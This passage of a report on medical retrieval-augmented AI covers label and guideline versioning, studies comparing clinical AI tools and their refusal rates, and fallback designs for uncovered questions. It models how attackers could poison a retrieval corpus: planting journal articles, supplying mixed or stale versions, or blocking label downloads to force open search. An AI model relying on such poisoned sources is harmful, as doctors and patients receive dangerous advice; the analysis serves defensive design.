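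Congress passed that law, the MODERN Labeling Act, in 2020. It allows updates to certain generic labels after the brand's withdrawal, for instance when new evidence appears or doctors have accepted a use that the label omits. According to Pink Sheet's *Oncology Drug Safety Is Key Focus In US FDA’s Generic Label Updates*, the FDA's cancer center had already launched Project Renewal in 2018 to revise out-of-date prescribing information for old, widely used generic cancer drugs. Until a label is revised, a system that searches only labels could omit a standard cancer treatment even if it has the latest version of every file.

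Duke proposed a central list of side effects that all manufacturers' labels would refer to. The list would remove most of the disagreement between labels and give a retrieval system a single source to check. But if an attacker altered the list, no other labels would remain to contradict it.

### How quickly reference works absorb new evidence

Point-of-care references can change a page without waiting for a regulator or a brand manufacturer. In *How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks?*, Jeffery, Navarro and colleagues (2012) tested how well four of these references kept their pages current. They chose 200 topics that all four covered and saved the pages between July and November 2011. They then searched a database of high-quality studies for trials and reviews that were newer than each page and differed from its advice.

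| Reference | Average days since last update | Topics with newer, differing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DynaMed | 170 | 23% |
| UpToDate | 427 | 52% |
| Best Practice | 435 | 60% |
| PIER | 488 | 55% |

These percentages overstate the share of pages that are wrong. An editor may read a new trial and reasonably leave the advice unchanged, which is why Jeffery and colleagues call their findings "potential" updates. But some of the missing evidence concerned harm. For example, Best Practice had not yet included a finding that a clotting drug was harmful in patients with bleeding in the brain.

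For *Speed of updating online evidence based point of care summaries* (2011), Banzi, Cinquini and colleagues checked every month whether five references had cited important new systematic reviews. The editors of another reference, Essential Evidence Plus, objected in a reply that they deliberately set a "higher bar" for new evidence to keep their text short. One review they had left out, on a treatment for sleep apnea, only supported what doctors already did. A reference that quickly cites every new review may be no safer than one that cites only those that change practice.

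Both tests are about 15 years old, too old to rank today's products. *DynaMed*, a more recent review of that reference, describes its information as updated daily. That probably means editors change some pages every day, so the methotrexate page could still be old.

### The hormone therapy warnings

A recent change to US labels shows how long one decision can take to spread. Hormone treatments for menopause had carried boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US label, since 2003, following the large Women's Health Initiative trials. The warnings covered heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. On November 10, 2025, HHS (2025) announced that the FDA would begin removing them, arguing that the women in the key trial were 63 on average and took a hormone formulation no longer common.

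Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* reported that the change would affect more than 20 products. RAPS reported that the FDA also wanted companies to delete the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time. The boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining would stay on estrogen-only products that act throughout the body.

After the announcement, each company had to propose new wording and the FDA had to approve it before a label changed. According to the notice from epocrates, a point-of-care reference, the first six approvals came on February 12, 2026, 94 days after the announcement. By then 29 companies had submitted proposals. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reported three more approvals on October 30, almost a year after the announcement. The Israeli news site ynet reported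 in *ההתנפלות על מדבקות לגיל המעבר* (2026) that the agency was still working on the rest.

Two estradiol patches could have different boxed warnings at the end of October 2026 even though both labels were the latest approved versions, so a version check would pass both. If a doctor asked whether estradiol patches had a boxed warning about breast cancer, the system could answer yes or no depending on which label ranked first, whereas the correct answer would specify the product.

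A new product's label can contain outdated advice. On October 20, the FDA (2026) approved the first generic of Climara Pro, a weekly hormone patch. If the brand's label still had the old boxed warning that day, the generic's label would have copied wording that the agency was trying to remove. Ranking labels by date would then favor the older advice.

The way software splits a label can also affect the answers a system gives. HealthDay's *First Generic Combo Hormone Patch Could Make Menopause Relief More Affordable* (2026) pointed out that the risks removed from the boxed warning still appear in another section. A system that retrieved only the new boxed warning might suggest that the FDA no longer recognized any risk of breast cancer.

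Reference works covered the change faster. The Medical Letter's *Label Changes for Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026) came out four days after the first approvals and explained the change clearly, but it credited the decision to an analysis by an FDA advisory committee. According to ynet, the agency had convened no advisory committee and had relied on a panel of doctors and influencers. Professional guidance took longer. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued new guidance on menopausal symptoms in October 2026, its first in 12 years, ynet reported.

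The old boxed warning had some basis. A 2025 analysis summarized by The Medical Letter found no increase in heart and artery disease among women aged 50 to 59 with hot flashes who took the hormones, but a significant increase among those aged 70 or over. Castanet reported that the new labels mostly match existing guidelines for younger women, but Reshma Ramachandran of Yale objected that removing the warnings without a clear justification might mislead patients. The case for revising the warning is fairly strong, but a hospital had reason to read the new wording before adopting it.

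### Keeping track of versions

Every document in the index needs an effective date, the day its current text came into force. The evidence behind the text may be older than that date suggests. One of the Spanish guidelines, on stroke, appeared in 2009 but relied on a literature search begun in 2007. Jeffery and colleagues ignored the dates on the reference works' pages because publishers did not consistently explain whether the dates referred to the last search or the last edit. In their sample, PIER had updated its page on narrowed kidney arteries in December 2009 without citing an important trial from the month before. An operator should therefore store the date of the last literature search separately if the publisher provides it.

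If a hospital wanted no more than 10% of its recommendations to be out of date, the Spanish figures suggest they should expire after about 16 months. Expiry should trigger a review, because 90% of the expiring recommendations would still be valid and deleting them all would do more harm than good. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, add that a fixed review date wastes effort in slow-moving fields and comes too late in fast-moving ones. A cancer guideline may need a much shorter period than one on pressure ulcers.

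In a withdrawal notice, the publisher identifies exactly which text doctors should stop using. A notice stored apart from its guideline does little good, so the operator should mark the guideline as withdrawn and exclude its passages from the search. If only some recommendations are obsolete, each recommendation needs its own status.

A new version of a guideline or label should replace the old one in the searchable index. Suppose an operator never deletes old versions of the methotrexate label, and the index now holds nine versions. Their vectors would be nearly identical, and the ranking among them could be close to random. If the system retrieved five of the nine at random, it would miss the current version 44% of the time. Even if it retrieved the current version, a method that chooses the most common answer would favor the answer from the four older ones.

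When a document is updated, software should also replace all of its passages in one step. Otherwise the system may combine a new dosing section with old contraindications, which the publisher never issued together. The Update Framework calls this a mix-and-match attack when it is done deliberately. The operator can keep old versions for investigators in a separate archive that the retriever cannot access.

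Finally, the answer should show the date its source was last revised. A doctor who sees "label revised March 2019" may decide to look for a newer one. But a recent date can give false reassurance, since the company may have changed only its address on the label. It would help to also show when the system last confirmed that no newer version existed.

### Fast updates and time for review

Adopting each new version of a guideline or drug label immediately is the best protection against out-of-date text, but it conflicts with the best protection against a bad edit, which is to wait until someone has read the new version. If a hospital holds an update for two weeks, its doctors keep retrieving the old text during that time.

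A 14-day hold would be too long for an urgent safety warning, but it matters less for changes that already take months. According to *Achieving synchrony*, safety-label updates go through data submission, expert review, negotiation between company and regulator, and public communication. The first hormone therapy labels took 94 days from the announcement, so a 14-day hold would have lengthened the wait by 15%. For the three patches approved in October, it would have added 4%.

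A hospital can reduce the conflict by separating downloading from adoption. The software fetches and verifies every new version immediately, which exposes a freeze, then queues it for a pharmacist to review. It should record the version number when the file arrives, not when the pharmacist approves it. Suppose the index uses version 10 of the methotrexate label and version 12 is awaiting review. If the software has recorded only version 10, an attacker could supply version 11 as an apparent update, but software that has recorded version 12 will reject the older file.

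Under a rule that delays only changes that relax a warning, the system would have kept the old boxed warning on hormone therapy at first, with a note telling doctors that the FDA had approved a label without it. The queue also needs a deadline, after which a senior pharmacist has to accept or reject the change. Without one, a busy department could leave the old label in place for months.

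## Questions the curated sources cannot answer, and the return to open literature

Even a corpus with the latest version of every document leaves some questions unanswered. A doctor may ask how to use methotrexate for idiopathic granulomatous mastitis, a rare inflammatory disease of the breast. The drug's label does not mention the disease, and most of the evidence comes from small groups of patients described in journals. The operator has to choose a fallback for questions the permitted sources do not cover. If the fallback is to search the open literature, an attacker who could not change the label only needs to get an article published.

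### Where the gaps are

Rare diseases often lack guidelines because a panel needs studies to assess and a sponsor to pay for the work. Publishers also cannot cover every combination of conditions a patient might have. One hundred common conditions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and trials often exclude patients who have more than one condition. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that in some specialties good evidence supports less than 20% of daily medical decisions.

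Doctors also prescribe drugs off-label, for purposes the regulator has not approved. For example, they use methotrexate to end an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. A system that searched only drug labels might return the warning against taking methotrexate during pregnancy, which is misleading here, although it is right for a woman with arthritis. Specialist guidelines cover this use, so including them in the corpus closes the gap, though it probably remains for granulomatous mastitis.

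Some questions are about individual studies or recent findings. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of lightly reworded questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence. One physician asked what percentage of patients in OPRA, a rectal cancer trial, had a particular stage of disease. A guideline would have little reason to give that figure. Another asked whether semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, is associated with a disease of the retina. Evidence of such a link would normally appear in journals before it reached the drug's label. But a third asked what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, which any good reference work explains.

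A wider search cannot answer some questions about local practice. A doctor who wants to know which antibiotics still work against the bacteria on a particular ward needs the hospital's own laboratory data. A journal article about another hospital could lead the system to give a confident but wrong answer. The system should refer this doctor to the laboratory or the local formulary.

Other gaps exist because of copyright. NICE and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers that writes widely used cancer guidelines, let doctors read their guidelines online but control reuse of the text. An operator therefore has to check each body's current terms on AI, and may need a license, before copying anything into an index. Until the operator has permission, the system can link the doctor to the official page. Searching journals for a summary of the missing guideline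 is a poor substitute, since the summary may describe an old version or come from someone with no connection to the panel that wrote the guideline.

### How often UpToDate's assistant declined to answer

Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared two clinical tools with three general-purpose models in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They used 100 anonymous queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT during ordinary work. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, UpToDate Expert AI refused 19. OpenEvidence and the three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each refused between one and three. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above ordinary search results, refused six.

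One would expect this pattern if coverage mattered. UpToDate's assistant draws on one publisher's content, OpenEvidence searches a large body of journals, and the general models could search the web. But the test had only 100 questions, so UpToDate's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

A refusal can have causes other than a gap in the handbook. The queries came from a general chatbot, and clinicians use chatbots for tasks such as drafting letters, which a reference tool may reject as outside its purpose. The retriever may also have missed a relevant page, or the publisher may have told the model to decline certain subjects. A system can also answer a question that its sources do not cover, by extrapolating from a passage about something similar.

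Let c be coverage, the share of questions that the sources can answer. Let u be the share of uncovered questions that the system refuses, and f the share of covered questions that it refuses anyway. Then

refusal rate = (1 − c)u + cf

If the system refuses every uncovered question and 5% of the covered ones, a refusal rate of 19% implies coverage of about 85%. If it refuses only half of the uncovered questions and none of the covered ones, the same rate implies coverage of 62%. To measure coverage directly, someone would have to search the handbook by hand for each of the 100 answers.

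Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three of them rated each answer. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. Google's free summary scored 3.27, slightly above both clinical products.

UpToDate's score is hard to interpret without knowing how the refusals were counted. If the physicians gave each refusal the minimum of 1 on every measure, the other 81 answers would have averaged about 3.68, higher than any of the general models, and a hospital would need a good fallback for the questions UpToDate refuses. If the average left the refusals out, the answers themselves were weaker, and the hospital would need to replace the product.

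Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucination. That is mildly reassuring about all six, but 100 questions are too few to detect a modest difference in rare errors. In notes explaining low scores, the physicians described 52 problems with OpenEvidence's answers, 20 with UpToDate's, 21 with GPT-5.2's and 19 with Claude's, not counting refusals. These counts are only a rough guide, because the notes were optional and the team sorted them into categories afterward.

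The study also used two public tests, in which both clinical tools again came last. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of 500 medical exam questions correctly and UpToDate 88.4%. Those questions may have been in the general models' training data. OpenAI developed the other test, HealthBench, and the three general models being tested also graded the answers. A referee objected that this was circular, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as its main evidence.

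### A rival study with questions from OpenEvidence

Feng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result a few weeks later. They tested OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, using 620 questions that physicians submitted to OpenEvidence between June 7 and June 14, 2026. In the survey, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabeled answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one on five measures.

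The main result is a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence scored 25 points on accuracy, 30 on clinical usefulness and 39 on the quality of its sources. These leads may seem more decisive than they are, because many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for instance, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%. When the team counted only strong preferences, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 10 points.

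| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | 100 queries to a hospital's private GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence only |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Chose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page | Direct software connection |
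| Who ran the data collection | The research team | OpenEvidence, which also paid the graders |

In both studies, the questions came from people who had already chosen one kind of tool. Doctors open a chatbot for requests that suit a chatbot and OpenEvidence for a quick summary of the evidence, so each set of questions probably favored the kind of system it came from. Feng and colleagues also removed follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation and summaries, leaving the tasks OpenEvidence was built for.

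OpenEvidence's role in the second study is a further reason for caution. The company helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid participants. Only 1.2% of the physicians completed it. However, none of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 23 points compared with 34 among account holders.

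*Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article by Spichak in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports the companies' objections to the NYU study. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and published the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate criticized the small sample, the lack of a rigorous reference standard and the difficulty of reproducing the results. The last criticism has some merit, since the team released only sample questions.

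Others can check the second study because its questions are public. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has already used all 620 questions to study whether models favor their own answers when grading. Feng and colleagues also saw this problem when GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, although the physicians placed it last on all five measures.

For a hospital considering a closed corpus, the second study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It did not include UpToDate or any other product limited to one publisher's handbook. OpenEvidence won by searching a broad pool of journals, so its success supports well-designed literature search, not strict curation. An answer preferred over a rival's may also still be inadequate, since both could be poor.

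### Questions with no published answer

Searching more literature helps only if someone has studied the question. Low and colleagues tested this with 50 questions that were the same as, or similar to, ones physicians had asked when they needed more evidence for a decision. Each question compared two treatments in a defined group of patients. Three reviewers searched the literature and classed a question as novel if they found no obvious match.

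OpenEvidence answered 86% of the 50 questions, but nine physicians judged its answers relevant and evidence-based for only 24% of all 50. It met that standard for 10 of the 27 questions with published research and 2 of the 23 novel ones. A hospital that counted only refusals would therefore have greatly overestimated how many of these questions OpenEvidence could handle.

Three general models, which answered without a search tool, met the standard for 2% to 10% of the questions. A fifth system, ChatRWD, met it for 58%. It turns the doctor's question into a small study and runs it on the records of 63 million US patients, so it can produce evidence that nobody has published. It also makes mistakes, and in one case its list of migraine medicines included antibiotics.

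Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, employed many of the researchers, and the physicians could tell which system had written each answer. The team chose only questions that suited a comparison of patient records and excluded questions about dosage, so the 24% is a poor estimate for everyday drug questions. OpenEvidence has also changed a great deal since 2024. But because no search tool can find a study that does not exist, the difference between questions with and without published research is likely to persist.

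MedRAG, a 2024 project, assembled the textbook, StatPearls and PubMed collections that Xian and colleagues later used in their poisoning tests. In the MedRAG experiments, adding PubMed abstracts helped mainly with questions about research findings, and much less with exam questions, which textbooks already cover. The project's models are long out of date, but an operator can still expect PubMed to help most with questions that handbooks leave out.

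### Errors on questions the sources do cover

A good guideline can considerably improve a model's answers to the questions it covers. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on oral cancer. They asked five models each question twice, once with no source text and once with the five most relevant passages from the guideline. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers against the guideline without being told which answers had used the passages.

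With the guideline, the share of answers containing false or invented claims fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain was large for the weaker models but only 0.30 points for GPT-5, too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5's rate of false claims still fell from 28% to 4%.

These rates depend on how the answers were graded. In an earlier round, human reviewers found false claims in 1.3% of answers from Mistral Small 3.2, while the automated grader later found them in 36% of that model's answers without the guideline. The results were much closer in a second round, where human experts found false claims in 16.5% of all answers and the grader in 18.2%. But the experts could tell with 98.5% accuracy whether an answer had used the guideline, so they weren't really blinded, and their agreement with the grader may partly reflect a shared bias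 toward guideline-like answers.

Every question came from the guideline, so the test did not measure how the tools would handle questions outside it. The guideline dates from March 2021 and would not cover a treatment introduced since then. Even on questions drawn from the guideline, limiting the search to it did not clearly improve accuracy. In the first round, the limited tool scored 3.80 and a tool that searched the wider research literature scored 3.50, a difference that was not significant.

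Even when the corpus covers a question, the system may fail to find the right passage or use it correctly. The retriever's top five passages included the relevant guideline text for 92% of the questions, so about one question in twelve could look like a gap in the corpus even though the answer was there. When the team gave one model the correct section, its accuracy rose to 4.96 out of 5 and the false claims disappeared.

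Medication questions show the same risk of misreading. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a health librarians' association, a University of Wisconsin–Madison team asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and found inaccuracies both in its answers and in its summaries of sources. Errors in the summaries are especially hard for a doctor to notice, because the citation leads to a real and possibly excellent paper. The evidence on this is thin. Pharmacy Times (2026) reported in July that a PubMed search found only two studies of the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information.

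If the system misreads a correct label, the operator should fix the retrieval or the prompt. Sending the question to the open literature would give the model more text to misread.

### Four fallbacks

The safest fallback against planted text is for the system to tell the doctor that its sources do not answer the question, so that no outside passage reaches the prompt. To make the refusal useful, the system also lists the sources it searched, shows the closest relevant passage and gives the phone number of a pharmacist or specialist who can help. If the question is about methotrexate for granulomatous mastitis, the system could add that the label does describe the drug's general dangers.

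But a doctor whose question is refused still has to treat the patient. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston research center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a dose, and a general model for tricky cases. If other doctors do the same, a strict system will move some questions to products whose use the hospital neither controls nor records. A poisoned source could still mislead the doctor there, while the hospital would count the question as a safe refusal.

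A system can instead answer from the model's memory. A document planted in the search index then cannot affect the answer, though poisoned training data still could. The main problem is ordinary error. Without the German guideline, 26% to 64% of the models' answers contained false claims. Low and colleagues failed to find a quarter of ChatGPT's citations on PubMed, and more than 40% of those from Claude and Gemini. Newer models are better, but a doctor still has no passage to check, and a model's memory is weakest on the rare diseases and recent findings that cause many of the gaps.

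The next option is to search the open literature and attach a warning to the answer. This gives the doctor real papers to read, and for many questions the curated sources don't cover, it is the only way to get any evidence. But it also lets anyone who can publish an article get text into the model's prompt. The warning helps only if doctors read it. If 19% of questions triggered one, a doctor who asked 20 questions a day would see about four, and would probably soon start to ignore them.

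Searching the open web leaves the fewest questions unanswered but offers the least protection against poisoned sources. The general models in the NYU study had web search and refused at most three questions in 100. Web search would also let in blogs, company pages and preprints like those about the invented eye disease bixonimania. For clinical questions, it adds little trustworthy evidence that a journal search would miss, mainly official safety notices. An operator can get those notices by adding regulators' websites to the allowlist, without admitting the rest of the web.

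### What happens when 81% of questions are covered

Suppose a closed corpus answers 81% of doctors' questions and the system sends the other 19% to an open search. The 81% is UpToDate's answer rate, used here for illustration, though answering a question is not the same as covering it. Suppose also that an attack on a question succeeds 36% of the time in the open literature and 0.4% of the time in the closed corpus, as in the earlier illustration of the three steps of an attack.

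If the attacker picks a question without knowing whether the corpus covers it, the chance of success is

0.81 × 0.004 + 0.19 × 0.36 ≈ 0.072

or about 7%. That is a fivefold improvement on searching the open literature for everything. If the attacker deliberately picks an uncovered question, the chance goes back to 36%, as though the hospital had never bought the curated sources.

| Design | Questions answered from open text | Success against a random question | Success against an uncovered question |
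|---|---|---|---|
| Open search for every question | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| Closed corpus, then open search | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Closed corpus, then decline | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The uncovered question may be even easier to attack than the table suggests. Few genuine papers discuss methotrexate for granulomatous mastitis, so a false one is more likely to be retrieved into the prompt. The model is also less likely to have learned the right answer in training. Guidelines and labels are public, so attackers can see which subjects they omit.

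Restriction still limits how many patients an attacker can reach. If doctors ask about the usual methotrexate schedule for arthritis 1,000 times a year and about the drug's use in granulomatous mastitis five times, the closed corpus would give an expected 1,000 × 0.004, or four, poisoned answers for arthritis and 5 × 0.36, or about two, for the rare disease. An open search for both questions would raise the arthritis figure to 360. Common questions tend to be the best covered, so the closed corpus protects most patients even though it does nothing extra for the few with the rare disease. The low numbers would not deter an attacker who wants to harm or influence a specialist's small group of patients.

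The open fallback can also bypass the corpus on questions the corpus normally covers. If the methotrexate label fails to load, or an attacker blocks its download and the old copy expires, the system may treat the arthritis question as uncovered and search the journals. An attacker can therefore get around the corpus by making the label unavailable, without altering it. To prevent this, the software should keep a list of the drugs and diseases the corpus is supposed to cover. If a doctor asks about one of them and the retriever finds nothing, the system should report a fault and decline to answer.

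### Safeguards for a wider search

The change from curated sources to open literature has to be obvious to the doctor. The simplest method is for the system to stop after the curated search, show what is missing, and let the doctor press a button to search journals. The new answer should appear separately, with its sources labeled as unvetted. If the system blends both kinds of source into one paragraph, the doctor may trust a sentence from a planted article because a drug label is cited beside it. A separate step also gives the hospital a record of which questions its curated sources didn't answer.

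The system can apply stricter rules to open text than to curated text. It could exclude preprints and retracted papers, and refuse to use a dose from a report on one patient. It could also check what it finds against the curated sources. For example, no label covers methotrexate for granulomatous mastitis, but every methotrexate label warns about the danger of taking the drug daily by mistake. A pharmacist could write a rule that blocks any daily schedule for a non-cancer use. Checking against the curated sources is probably the most valuable safeguard for drug questions, because those sources usually cover the drug even if they do not cover the disease.

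Another rule is to require at least two independent studies before the system states a conclusion. The attacker in the earlier example, who tries 20 journals with a 5% chance at each, has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance. The chance of at least two is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

The rule therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than half if the journals decide independently, and it forces the attacker to write several convincing articles. It still protects far less than a closed corpus does. The software must also check that the studies have different research teams and different patients. Two papers about the same 30 patients count as one study, as do a trial and a review that merely repeats its result.

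The rule works worst for the questions that most need the wider search. A rare disease may have only one genuine study, which the rule would reject along with the false ones. The system could still show the doctor that study as a single unconfirmed report, without basing advice on it. A doctor who reads "one series of 19 patients, no comparison group" can judge the evidence better than one who reads a recommended dose.

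Human review gives stronger protection but takes time. A hospital whose doctors ask 1,000 questions a day would have 190 that the curated sources don't cover. If a pharmacist or medical librarian needed 15 minutes for each, the reviews would take about 48 hours of staff time a day, which is roughly six people's work. Reviewing only the tenth of these questions where an error could be most dangerous, such as those about doses and contraindications, would take less than five hours. The hospital can also save each reviewed answer, with its date and sources, in a separate part of the corpus, so that the next doctor who asks about granulomatous mastitis gets the answer immediately. These saved answers need expiry dates too, and a second person should approve each one because the staff who write them gain write access to the corpus.

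### Weighing no answer against a poisoned one

Declining has a cost that poisoning tests do not measure. A patient with a rare disease may miss an effective treatment because the doctor never learned of the one paper that described it. Let B be the benefit of a correct answer, H the harm of a wrong one and w the chance that the answer from open literature is wrong, all compared with giving no answer. Searching the open literature is then worthwhile if

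(1 − w)B > wH

If 5% of the answers are wrong, the search is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. This is easily true when the question is whether a drug can cause a mild rash, but not when it is how often to take methotrexate, because a wrong answer can kill the patient and the doctor can usually spend ten minutes phoning a pharmacist instead.

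On present evidence, misreading and weak studies contribute far more to w than poisoning does. Researchers have repeatedly found ordinary errors in these tools, but no confirmed attack on a clinical source is known. An average error rate understates the danger from an attacker, however, because an attacker can choose a question for which H is very large, whereas ordinary errors occur on harmless and dangerous questions alike. When deciding which questions may go to an open search, a hospital should therefore consider how much damage a wrong answer could do, and not just whether its own sources have a gap.

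The comparison also depends on what the doctor would do after a refusal. A specialist with a week to decide can read the papers and ask colleagues, so a refusal does little harm. A doctor in an emergency department at night may have no one to ask. For that doctor, the system could immediately show the general safety information from the drug's label, with the number of the on-call pharmacist or poison center, and list papers from the open literature separately, without a suggested dose.
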